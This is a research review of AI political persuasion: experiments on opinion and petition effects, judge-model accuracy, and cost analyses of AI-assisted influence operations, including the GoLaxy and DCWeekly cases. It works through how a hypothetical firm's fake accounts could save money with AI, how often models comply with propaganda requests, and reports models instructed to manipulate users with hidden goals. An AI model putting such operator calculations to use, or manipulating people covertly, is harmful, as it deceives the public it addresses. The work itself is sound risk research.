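*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) measured differences in persuasiveness among seven frontier models in experiments with 19,145 people. It is not yet known whether human or AI raters can identify those differences without running the experiment.

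### Picking the message that works

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, points out that several early studies of AI persuasion recorded only how persuasive people said the text was, not whether it persuaded them. Health campaigners have likewise for years chosen between draft messages by asking an audience which is more convincing. Researchers in that field call judged persuasiveness "perceived message effectiveness" and compare it with "actual message effectiveness", meaning the change in attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

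In 2018, persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages that had both ratings and outcomes. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between rankings by rating and rankings by effect was −0.05.

People who work in politics are also poor at predicting which political messages will persuade. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 real campaign messages on 21 issues in an experiment with 23,167 people. They also asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results, and both groups did barely better than chance. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which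 messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners reported direct involvement in developing messages. Neither experience nor expertise in the issue improved their predictions.

To see what such accuracy is worth, suppose the firm behind the *Coast Courier* has two drafts about the pipeline. One would move readers by an average of 0.03 points and the other by 0.02, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random gives an expected 0.025 points per exposure. If the firm runs the higher-rated draft, and ratings are right 58% of the time, it can expect

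0.58 × 0.03 + 0.42 × 0.02 = 0.0258

Over 50,000 exposures, choosing by ratings yields 1,290 points, compared with 1,250 for a coin toss and 1,500 for always picking the better draft. The ratings therefore capture 40 of the 250 points available, or 16%. In general, a method that picks the better of two messages with probability p achieves 2p − 1 of the possible gain over a coin toss. An evaluator who compares two models by rating one article from each has the same problem, because at 58% accuracy the worse article gets the higher rating 42% of the time.

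Defenders of ratings cite *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a 2007 meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between judged persuasiveness and attitudes. That correlation compares people with one another, but an evaluator needs to compare messages. For example, a smoker who is already close to quitting may find an anti-smoking advert convincing and then quit, even if the advert made no difference.

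| | Article A: rating | Article A: shift | Article B: rating | Article B: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical resident | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Receptive resident | 9 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Across the four readings, ratings and shifts correlate at 0.92 because the receptive resident gives higher ratings and also shifts further. But the article with the higher average rating is the less effective one.

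*Politicizing mask-wearing* offers some evidence in favour of ratings. In the study, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' attitudes to masks. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, although every group overestimated the effects. Seven messages are too few to outweigh Broockman's 172, but some forecasters may do better on some subjects.

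Part of the difficulty may be that messages differ little in how persuasive they are. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 writing choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses, and found small average differences in persuasiveness. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports a typical case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In pretests, people rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. In the full test that followed, all four messages tested strengthened people's intentions to follow health guidelines compared with no message, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message.

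If messages differ so little in influence, an operator who picks the wrong one doesn't lose much. The greater risk is that an evaluator may mistake a wide gap in ratings for a wide gap in influence.

### Judge models and changed minds

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) tested whether models could replace people in measuring how persuasive an argument is. People rated how far they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument. The models' scores "did not correlate well" with the human results. Anthropic suggested that the models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with anything they read, or lack the social understanding that the task requires.

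Newer models still often misjudge which replies persuade. Chen and colleagues tested eight of them, including GPT-5.5, on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. The models judged each reply separately in the role of the poster and were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The best model's accuracy was similar to that of the human ratings in O'Keefe's review.

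Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. Replies that brought in new material did better with people and worse with models. The models gave too much weight to appeals to credibility, such as personal experience or expert sources, and too little to emotion. Purely emotional replies changed the poster's view 42% of the time, but the models accepted only 24% of them. Only about 60 replies were purely emotional, so that gap is uncertain. If it holds up, judge models could underrate the frightening or indignant posts that propagandists like to write.

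ChangeMyView is a harsh test in one respect, because each label records one person's reaction, and even a perfect judge of average persuasiveness would often be wrong. *Change My View?* (2026), another study of the forum, notes that the mark for a changed view almost certainly misses smaller shifts. The posters have also invited people to argue with them, unlike readers of propaganda. A randomized experiment that showed each message to many people would be a fairer test of judge models.

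Ψ-Bench's judge appears to do far better on debates from the same forum. Given a random pair of debates, one successful and one unsuccessful, it scores the successful one higher for effect 96% of the time. But these were complete debates, in which the original poster may simply say that an argument was convincing. When Han and colleagues replaced the poster's last message with one written by a model, the figure fell to 67%, and to 61% if that model had no profile of the poster. The judge seems to be good at recognizing that someone has been persuaded, but an evaluation with simulated people also depends on the simulation's ability to predict who will be, which seems to be poor.

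Han and colleagues also had five people hold 50 conversations with a persuading model, then repeated the conversations with simulated versions of those people. The scores for effect in the two sets had a correlation of 0.45. This gives the simulation some support, but the same judge model scored both sets, so the comparison can't show whether its scores match changes of opinion.

### The case for rating text anyway

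The best argument for ratings is that they need few resources. Broockman and colleagues needed more than 23,000 people to estimate the effects of 172 short messages. Olejnik obtained 115,200 judgements of AI-written replies from a model on ordinary hardware, with no human raters. The results were also repeatable. When Olejnik reran the judge with its random variation switched off, no average score moved by more than 0.06 on a five-point scale. Developers can run such a test on every new version of a model, which would be impractical with a large survey.

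Testing on many topics can also make up for some inaccuracy in the ratings. Suppose one model's article is better than another's on every topic, and ratings pick the better article 58% of the time. With 101 topics, the ratings would favour the better model on most of them about 95% of the time, if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. A panel of judge models would therefore share many mistakes. A model that writes in the style the judges overrate, with plenty of credentials and little emotion, would gain on every topic, and adding topics wouldn't correct for it.

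Ratings are more reliable for judging whether a model can produce usable propaganda at all. Raters can reject an article that is off topic or argues for the wrong side without an opinion survey. The whole-article detector in the study by Jose and colleagues was accurate enough for this, agreeing with human annotators on at least 90% of the Llama 3.1 articles they checked. After further training to discourage propaganda, the share of Llama 3.1's articles that the detector flagged fell from 77% to as little as 10%. This drop shows that the model had largely stopped producing what the prompt asked for, but not how many readers the articles still flagged would persuade.

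When two models can both write usable posts, a half-point difference in rated quality is a weak reason to choose one over the other. The marketing firm probably cares more about price, speed and whether the model will refuse to write the next thousand posts.

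## Measured persuasion: how far AI text and conversation change opinions in experiments

Since ratings are a poor guide to whether a text changes minds, researchers also measure opinions directly, in randomized experiments.

In the standard design, researchers recruit people through a survey company and randomly choose who sees a persuasive message. Everyone then rates how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the two groups were chosen at random, their answers should have been the same on average without the message. The difference between their averages is the measured persuasion, or effect.

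Researchers usually report the effect in percentage points, but they use that term for two different quantities. Some studies report the increase in the share of people who agree, and others report the average movement on a 100-point scale. A message that moves everyone from 48 to 52 raises the average by 4 points, but it raises the share of people on the supporting side from 0% to 100%.

The meaning of the effect also depends on what the comparison group saw. If they saw nothing, the experiment estimates ē_model, the effect of an exposure to the model's text. If they read propaganda by human operators, it estimates ē_model − ē_alt, the part of uplift that comes from better text. This difference can be zero even when ē_model is large.

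### One message, read once

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each subject. They gave the model a sentence or two from the original and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans each read articles on two of the subjects and gave their opinions on the other four without reading anything.

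Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the main claim of the influence operators' original article. Agreement was 43.5% among those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% among those who read the original. The GPT-3 article therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, 3.9 fewer than the original did.

A fluent English speaker could roughly close that gap, either by improving the instructions (46.4%) or by discarding the two of the 18 articles that didn't make the intended point (45.6%). With better instructions and the best of three articles on each subject, agreement reached 52.7%. That last figure overstates what an operator would achieve, because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to identify the best articles, whereas an operator choosing by eye would often pick the wrong one.

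The choice of topics probably contributed to the effect too. Few Americans would have had firm views on whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Some participants may simply have repeated what they had just read.

Opinions on familiar policies move less. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested messages of 150 to 250 words on ten US policy issues. Their 25,982 participants saw no message, one by the researchers, or one by any of 24 language models. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the best commercial systems of early 2024. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points on the 100-point scale, and the fitted relationship was

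effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters / 37.9 billion)

By this formula, a tenfold increase in size adds 1.26 × ln 10, or 2.9 points, so each further point requires a much larger model. A curve that flattens out fitted the data even better, and it implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion.

The likely reason is that small models were unpersuasive when they wrote incoherently, wandered off the subject or argued for the wrong side, and the large ones had already stopped doing so. Once models avoided these mistakes, a 7-billion-parameter model that anyone could download was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages. All of these models are old, but the large ones already had perfect scores for staying on the subject, so newer models can't improve on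 that.

A small free model would therefore probably be persuasive enough for the *Coast Courier*'s articles. Any large gain from AI would have to come from more exposures or a different format.

### Conversation instead of a message

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Some participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. For direct comparison, others read a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead. The table shows how much the main changes added to the persuasive effect.

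| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a message, GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, apparently the same size | 3.5 |
| Second model choosing the replies, open-weight Llama models | 2.3 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

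Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the change in opinion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction or for tailoring over a generic message. The two studies broadly agree about tailoring. On interaction, I give more weight to the first experiment because it was larger, and a smaller one can easily miss a three-point gap.

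The second model in the table is a judge model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured the change in opinion. At each turn it picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. Judge models without such training did little better than guessing on the ChangeMyView replies, so training on measured outcomes seems to be why this one worked. An operator could copy the method but would need thousands of conversations with known results, which a covert campaign can't get by surveying its targets.

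Telling models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive than telling them to use psychological techniques such as storytelling or moral appeals, and each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with the facts prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. Telling a Llama model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors were apparently a by-product, and an operator gains little from instructing a model to lie.

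Findings about prompts may not carry over to later models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports that the same kind of prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people taking the model's side from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. The prompt reversed which model was more persuasive, so a ranking based on a single prompt could be misleading.

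The same research compared chatbots with a video of a human advocate, a format that real campaigns use. On college fees for illegal immigrants, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average and the video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and a typical conversation ran to seven turns, so it is unclear how much of the chatbots' advantage came from AI rather than from the longer format.

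### Against people who are trying

A fairer test compares AI with people who have a reason to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for right answers. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing, which was wrong about half the time.

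Quiz takers chose the answer they were pushed toward 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. The gap was wider when the pushed answer was wrong, at 45.7% against 35.4%. Some quiz takers would have answered wrongly without any persuasion, so the ten-point difference is more informative than either figure. Claude's influence faded during the quiz, but the humans' did not. An operator who uses the same account for months might therefore lose influence too, although a quiz with checkable answers is quite different from politics.

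*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined this experiment with six other studies comparing AI and human persuaders. The table describes all seven.

| Subject | AI model | Format | What the study measured | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | Answers chosen | 708 |
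| Political issues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | Attitude change | 8,411 |
| Political debates | GPT-4 | Conversation | Attitude change | 600 |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | One text | Policy support or intentions | 734 |
| Foreign propaganda | GPT-3 | One text | Agreement with the claim | 4,116 |
| Vaccination | GPT-3 | One text | Judged persuasiveness | 1,245 |
| Policy issues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | One text | Policy support | 1,608 |

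The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was negligible (0.02 standard deviations) and not statistically significant. About three quarters of the variation between results was more than chance would produce, so the average mixes settings where AI did better with settings where it did worse, and it does not show that the two are equally persuasive. It also mixes models several years apart, and the vaccination study measured only how persuasive the text was judged to be. Hölbling and colleagues found that model, format and subject together explained 82% of the differences between results, but a good fit is not hard to achieve with only 12 estimates.

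The search for studies ended in May 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger opponents. The experiments ran until May 2026, so they don't cover later models. Participants discussed UK policies for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who might be human or AI, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic.

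| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

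Speed appears to explain the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters.

This limit matters to an operator whose fake accounts pose as local residents, because an account that answers every comment in a second with 300 words will not pass for a neighbour. But the experiment barred people from pasting in prepared text, which a professional commentator would certainly use, so the gap between AI and a well-organized human team may be smaller than the one in the table. Even if AI only matched elite debaters, it would still be useful to a firm that can't afford to hire them.

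### From opinions to petitions

In the *Coast Courier* example, the client ended up with a handful of signatures. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured signatures directly. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, AI models asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing required a name and email address on a separate website. Conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

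The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

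I wouldn't conclude that opinion and action are unrelated, because every strategy in the second experiment raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, and a correlation is hard to detect with so little variation. Opinions moved mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but the increase in signing was mostly among existing supporters. An operation that aims to get its supporters to act could therefore succeed without changing any opinions, and a test of opinion change would not detect that success.

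### Does more manipulation mean more influence?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the number of manipulative tactics in a model's answers predicts their effect on people. If so, developers could count tactics instead of running these large experiments. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Its nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in discussions of public policy, investments and health supplements.

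Each participant was in one of three groups. In the first, the model was given a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told to use manipulative tactics. In the second, it was given the goal without those instructions and told not to deceive. The third group read cards arguing for one side. The researchers then compared changes in belief and willingness to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

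For the policy conversations, a judge model checked replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and attacks on other groups. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Both versions beat the cards on most outcomes. Neither version did significantly better than the other on any outcome, even though the instructed one gave manipulative replies more than three times as often.

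On the other two topics, instructions to manipulate did have an effect, strengthening existing beliefs about investments and changing more minds about supplements. But Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is not known whether the tactics caused these effects.

In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with smaller changes, and attacks on other groups with larger ones. These correlations are weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, because the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, neither kind of evidence supports using the frequency of tactics as a substitute for measuring the effect. Akbulut and colleagues studied only conversations and did not test the use of AI to write material for influence campaigns.

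In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a judge model rated the persuasion strategies that models used in 4,790 conversations. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change, although facts and persuasion were strongly linked in Hackenburg's experiments.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 could work out what a listener knew and wanted, then choose what to reveal. Against a perfectly rational bot that kept its preferences hidden, o3 did no better than chance, while people did moderately well. With human listeners, however, o3 was more persuasive than people overall. An evaluation of only the underlying skill would therefore have wrongly ranked people above o3 as persuaders.

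### What an operation would have to earn

Participants in these experiments are attentive and willing to listen, have no reason to distrust the source, and hear from no opponent. The marketing firm behind the *Coast Courier* would have to create these conditions itself.

Attention is probably the hardest to obtain. Hackenburg's participants were paid about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation with a persuader lasted 14 minutes. At 12.9 points each, 78 conversations would produce as much immediate opinion change as the 50,000 article exposures in the earlier example. The conversations would take only about 18 hours of residents' time, but the firm would have to find 78 people who want to discuss a gas pipeline with it.

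*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025) estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of exposure, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But the paper concludes that chatbots probably didn't pose a substantial threat at the time, because it was hard to get large numbers of people to have persuasive conversations with them.

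The listeners were also willing participants who had signed up for surveys, and researchers screened out those who failed a writing or engagement test. The AI's advantage over humans held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but every subgroup consisted of people who had agreed to take part. The data therefore don't include people who block strangers or never read about politics.

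People's trust in a chatbot seems to depend on whether they know it is meant to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation gave some protection. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used issues on which AI had proved especially persuasive, disclosing the intent to persuade reduced the effect. But *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) found that the country people thought the model came from made no difference, although with 403 participants it could have missed a modest one. Influence operations hide their intent, so an experiment that doesn't disclose it resembles an operation that hasn't been exposed. The firm would lose some of its persuasive effect whenever residents learned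 who was paying.

Participants also heard only one side and gave their opinion immediately, before a friend or a rival campaign could reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Forgetting and opposing messages could both have contributed, and the follow-up can't separate their effects.

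Long text conversations with an AI are now ordinary for many people, so laboratory experiments that use them look less artificial than they did when researchers were testing GPT-3. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. They start these conversations themselves, so nobody has to pay for their attention, and many presumably trust the answers. Some also call a chatbot into public arguments on social media.

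The reply applies most strongly to whoever controls the chatbot. A company that builds one, or a government that can pressure the company, could decide what the chatbot argues for. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* raises the possibility of malicious actors gaining control of such systems. The marketing firm has no such control. It could launch its own chatbot, which would start with no users, or have its fake accounts start conversations at a believable human pace. A resident who asks an ordinary chatbot about the dead fish may also get the opposing message that the experiments left out.

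## Production: what operators use AI for and what it saves them

The marketing firm behind the *Coast Courier* would struggle to get residents into long conversations with a chatbot, but it can use AI to publish more, or to publish the same amount with fewer people. How much this helps depends on which parts of the work AI takes over and how much those parts cost before.

### Which tasks AI does

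Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scammers and hackers as well as influence operations. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), these networks repeatedly added AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it.

The table sorts documented uses by task. Some come from *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), the analysis company Graphika's study of nine operations. Others come from OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), about a group of accounts that probably originated in China. The entries on GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, are based on leaked internal documents covered in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). These entries may reflect what the company hoped to sell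 more than what it did.

| Task | Documented use | Source | Do the usual misuse tests cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting posts and articles | Sneer Review: posts and comments in English, Chinese and Urdu | Sadek and Fulde-Hardy | Yes |
| Translation | Falsos Amigos: English versions of Chinese state television articles | Sadek and Fulde-Hardy | No |
| Images and video | Spamouflage: synthetic news presenters | Sadek and Fulde-Hardy | No |
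| Fake personas | Spamouflage: profile pictures and an invented American narrator | Sadek and Fulde-Hardy | Partly |
| Account management | GoLaxy: a dashboard for posting and commenting through hundreds of accounts | The Online Citizen | Hardly |
| Monitoring of targets | "Tech and Tariffs": help with designing social media monitoring systems | OpenAI | No |
| Reports to superiors | "Tech and Tariffs": editing of work reports | OpenAI | No |

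The tests concentrate on the first row, though DisElect also asks for account profiles. Anthropic's simulated campaign comes closest to covering account management.

Compliance tests would reveal little about several of the other tasks, because a request to tidy up a work report or translate a news article looks the same whoever makes it. A model that refused such requests would also fail legitimate users. For these tasks, an evaluator would have to measure how much time or money the operator saves.

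Operators also combine tools. In the Russian operation Stop News, they used ChatGPT to write prompts that OpenAI believes were meant for other companies' video generators, so a test of either model alone would miss part of the work. They also used ChatGPT to make adverts for unlicensed gambling. OpenAI (2025) considers this mix consistent with a commercial firm that runs influence operations alongside ordinary advertising, much like the one behind the *Courier*.

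### Musser's model of writing costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out what a language model would save an operator who needs large numbers of short social media posts. Without a model, a post costs w / L, the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts written in an hour. With one, the writer becomes a reviewer who prompts the model, reads its drafts and publishes the usable ones. Each usable post then costs

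(w / (α × L) + IC) / p

where α is how many times faster a person can produce and review a draft than write a post, IC is the cost of running the model once, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Dividing by p charges the rejected drafts to the ones that get through.

| Input | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| w: hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
| L: posts written per hour | 5 to 25 | 15 |
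| α: speed of reviewing relative to writing | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| IC: cost of running the model for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 |
| P: cost of getting caught and opening a new account | 0.5 to 2 hours' wages | 1.25 hours' wages |

The wages and writing speeds come from job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations, mainly the Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts during the 2016 US election. The range for α comes from studies of programmers, because nobody had timed propagandists. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges and varied p separately.

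On average, the model became cheaper than a human writer once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a plausible range of 12% to 51%. A model with 75% usable drafts cut the cost per post by about two thirds and saved roughly $3 million over ten million posts, though estimates of the savings ranged from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Suppose the sixty *Courier* accounts need 100,000 comments, and use Musser's midpoints with 75% of drafts usable. The cost of one comment is

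by hand: 5.47 / 15 = $0.365

with the model: (5.47 / 90 + 0.01) / 0.75 = $0.094

The firm saves 27 cents per comment, or 74%. Its writing bill falls from about $36,500 to $9,400.

Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. If the model were free, a comment would still cost 8 cents, so cheaper AI makes little difference while someone reads every draft. Dropping the reviewer would cut the cost to about a cent. Musser thought few operators would do this with 2023 models, unless they only wanted to flood a discussion and didn't care about quality. Newer models make it easier to do without a reviewer, but even free comments could save at most the original 36.5 cents each.

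Both compliance and text quality affect the cost through p. As a rough illustration, suppose that every compliant answer in InfoOps Bench is usable and that a refusal takes as long to review as a draft. Comments from GPT-5.6 Sol, which complied 44.5% of the time, would then cost 16 cents each, less than half the cost of writing them by hand. Comments from Claude Haiku 4.5, which complied 9% of the time, would cost 79 cents each. This overstates Haiku's cost, since anyone can skip a refusal at a glance. On these assumptions, a model can refuse quite often and still save an operator money.

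Improving a model that is already good saves much less than improving a poor one. Raising the share of usable drafts from 25% to 50% saves 14 cents per comment, while raising it from 75% to 100% saves only 2.4 cents. Large differences between models near the top of a quality scale may therefore have almost no effect on an operator's costs.

Musser also included the risk that the developer detects the misuse and closes the account. This adds P × λ / p to the cost of a usable post, where P is the cost of getting caught, λ is the chance of detection per draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. At the midpoint, P is $6.84, so a 0.1% chance of detection per draft adds less than a cent to each *Courier* comment, and a 1% chance adds 9 cents. Musser estimated that writing by hand would become cheaper only if the chance reached about 4%. But if a free model worked 90% as well, even ideal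 monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, because the operator would switch.

### When writing is a small part of the budget

Musser's model covers only the cost of content. If content takes up a share s of an operation's budget and AI cuts that cost by a fraction r, the operation saves s × r of its budget. Musser notes that maintaining many fake accounts often costs more than producing the content, in which case s is below one half.

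The next table adds two invented figures for the *Courier*'s other costs, such as accounts, phone numbers, advertising and meetings with the client. The last row assumes these costs rise in proportion to the number of comments.

| | Low other costs | High other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Other costs per comment | $0.15 | $3.00 |
| Total for 100,000 comments, by hand | $51,500 | $336,500 |
| Total for 100,000 comments, with the model | $24,400 | $309,400 |
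| Saving | 53% | 8% |
| Comments the original budget would now buy | 211,000 | 109,000 |

The same model more than doubles one firm's output but adds 9% to the other's. Even if the comments cost nothing, the second firm would save only 11%.

Few operators publish their accounts, so it is hard to tell which column is more realistic, but the Internet Research Agency offers a clue. Williams and colleagues cite figures of 400 staff and almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height. At Musser's writing speeds, one to five full-time people could write 1,000 short posts a week. The count probably misses many comments, and some of the pieces were blogs and memes that took longer. Even so, 400 is so far above five that much of the staff's work was presumably something other than drafting.

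The price of distribution also varies a great deal by platform. NATO StratCom COE, the research centre that published *Beyond Spam Bots*, paid relatively little when it bought fake engagement as a test. But sellers delivered 340% of the expected comments on Instagram adverts, about 25% on X and none on TikTok, and cheap comments are no use to an operator who can't get them onto the platform.

### GoLaxy and the supply of accounts

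Two Vanderbilt University researchers, Goldstein and Benson, obtained 399 pages of GoLaxy's documents and released them as *The GoLaxy Documents*. The documents describe a system that would monitor political events, choose people to target, write content for them and distribute it. GoLaxy claims to have filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users down to about 3,000 key figures. It also planned at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English.

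The documents describe the supply of convincing accounts as a bottleneck. According to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), Western platforms look for groups of accounts that behave alike, so each GoLaxy persona posts from its own device, through a stable internet address and within one time zone. This makes the accounts harder to detect but adds work for each one. GoLaxy also seems to have had trouble creating personas on Facebook, and its funding was limited.

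Brett Benson, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), he says people once thought that cost, scale and human labour limited the reach of propaganda, and that GoLaxy "showed those limits no longer apply." His claim is close to what Musser's model predicts for writing, but it doesn't fit GoLaxy's trouble with accounts.

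The documents are unreliable evidence for either side because some are sales pitches. A company seeking money has reason both to exaggerate what its system can do and to complain about a lack of funds. GoLaxy has denied the claims about it, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). There is little outside evidence of a large operation. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group that analysed the documents, confidently linked only four social media accounts to the company. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like the one the documents describe. But GoLaxy designed its accounts to avoid detection, so a failure to find them is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

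Human labour remains central elsewhere in the Chinese industry. Several companies sell software for managing paid or volunteer commenters. According to Ohlberg, the three main features of one such product are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. In Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI's Ben Nimmo describes the "cyber special operations" in the Takaichi user's reports as "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". A user with hundreds of colleagues posting by hand may benefit more from a model that edits the weekly report than from one that writes comments.

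Musser's figures may understate the savings from translation. Ohlberg points out that Chinese firms have plenty of people who can comment in Chinese but few who know foreign languages well enough. Suppose the *Courier*'s owners had to pay $30 an hour for a writer with native-level English. At 15 comments an hour, each comment would cost $2.00 by hand but still only 9 cents with a model and an ordinary reviewer. Using the table's high estimate for other costs, the total saving would rise from 8% to 38%. This assumes that the reviewer can recognize good English, which is doubtful, but the possible saving makes it strange that evaluators leave out translation.

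### DCWeekly before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines an operation that switched to AI partway through, which researchers rarely get to see. DCWeekly was a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other sites, mostly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. Around 20 September it began publishing rewritten articles instead. One of the first included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

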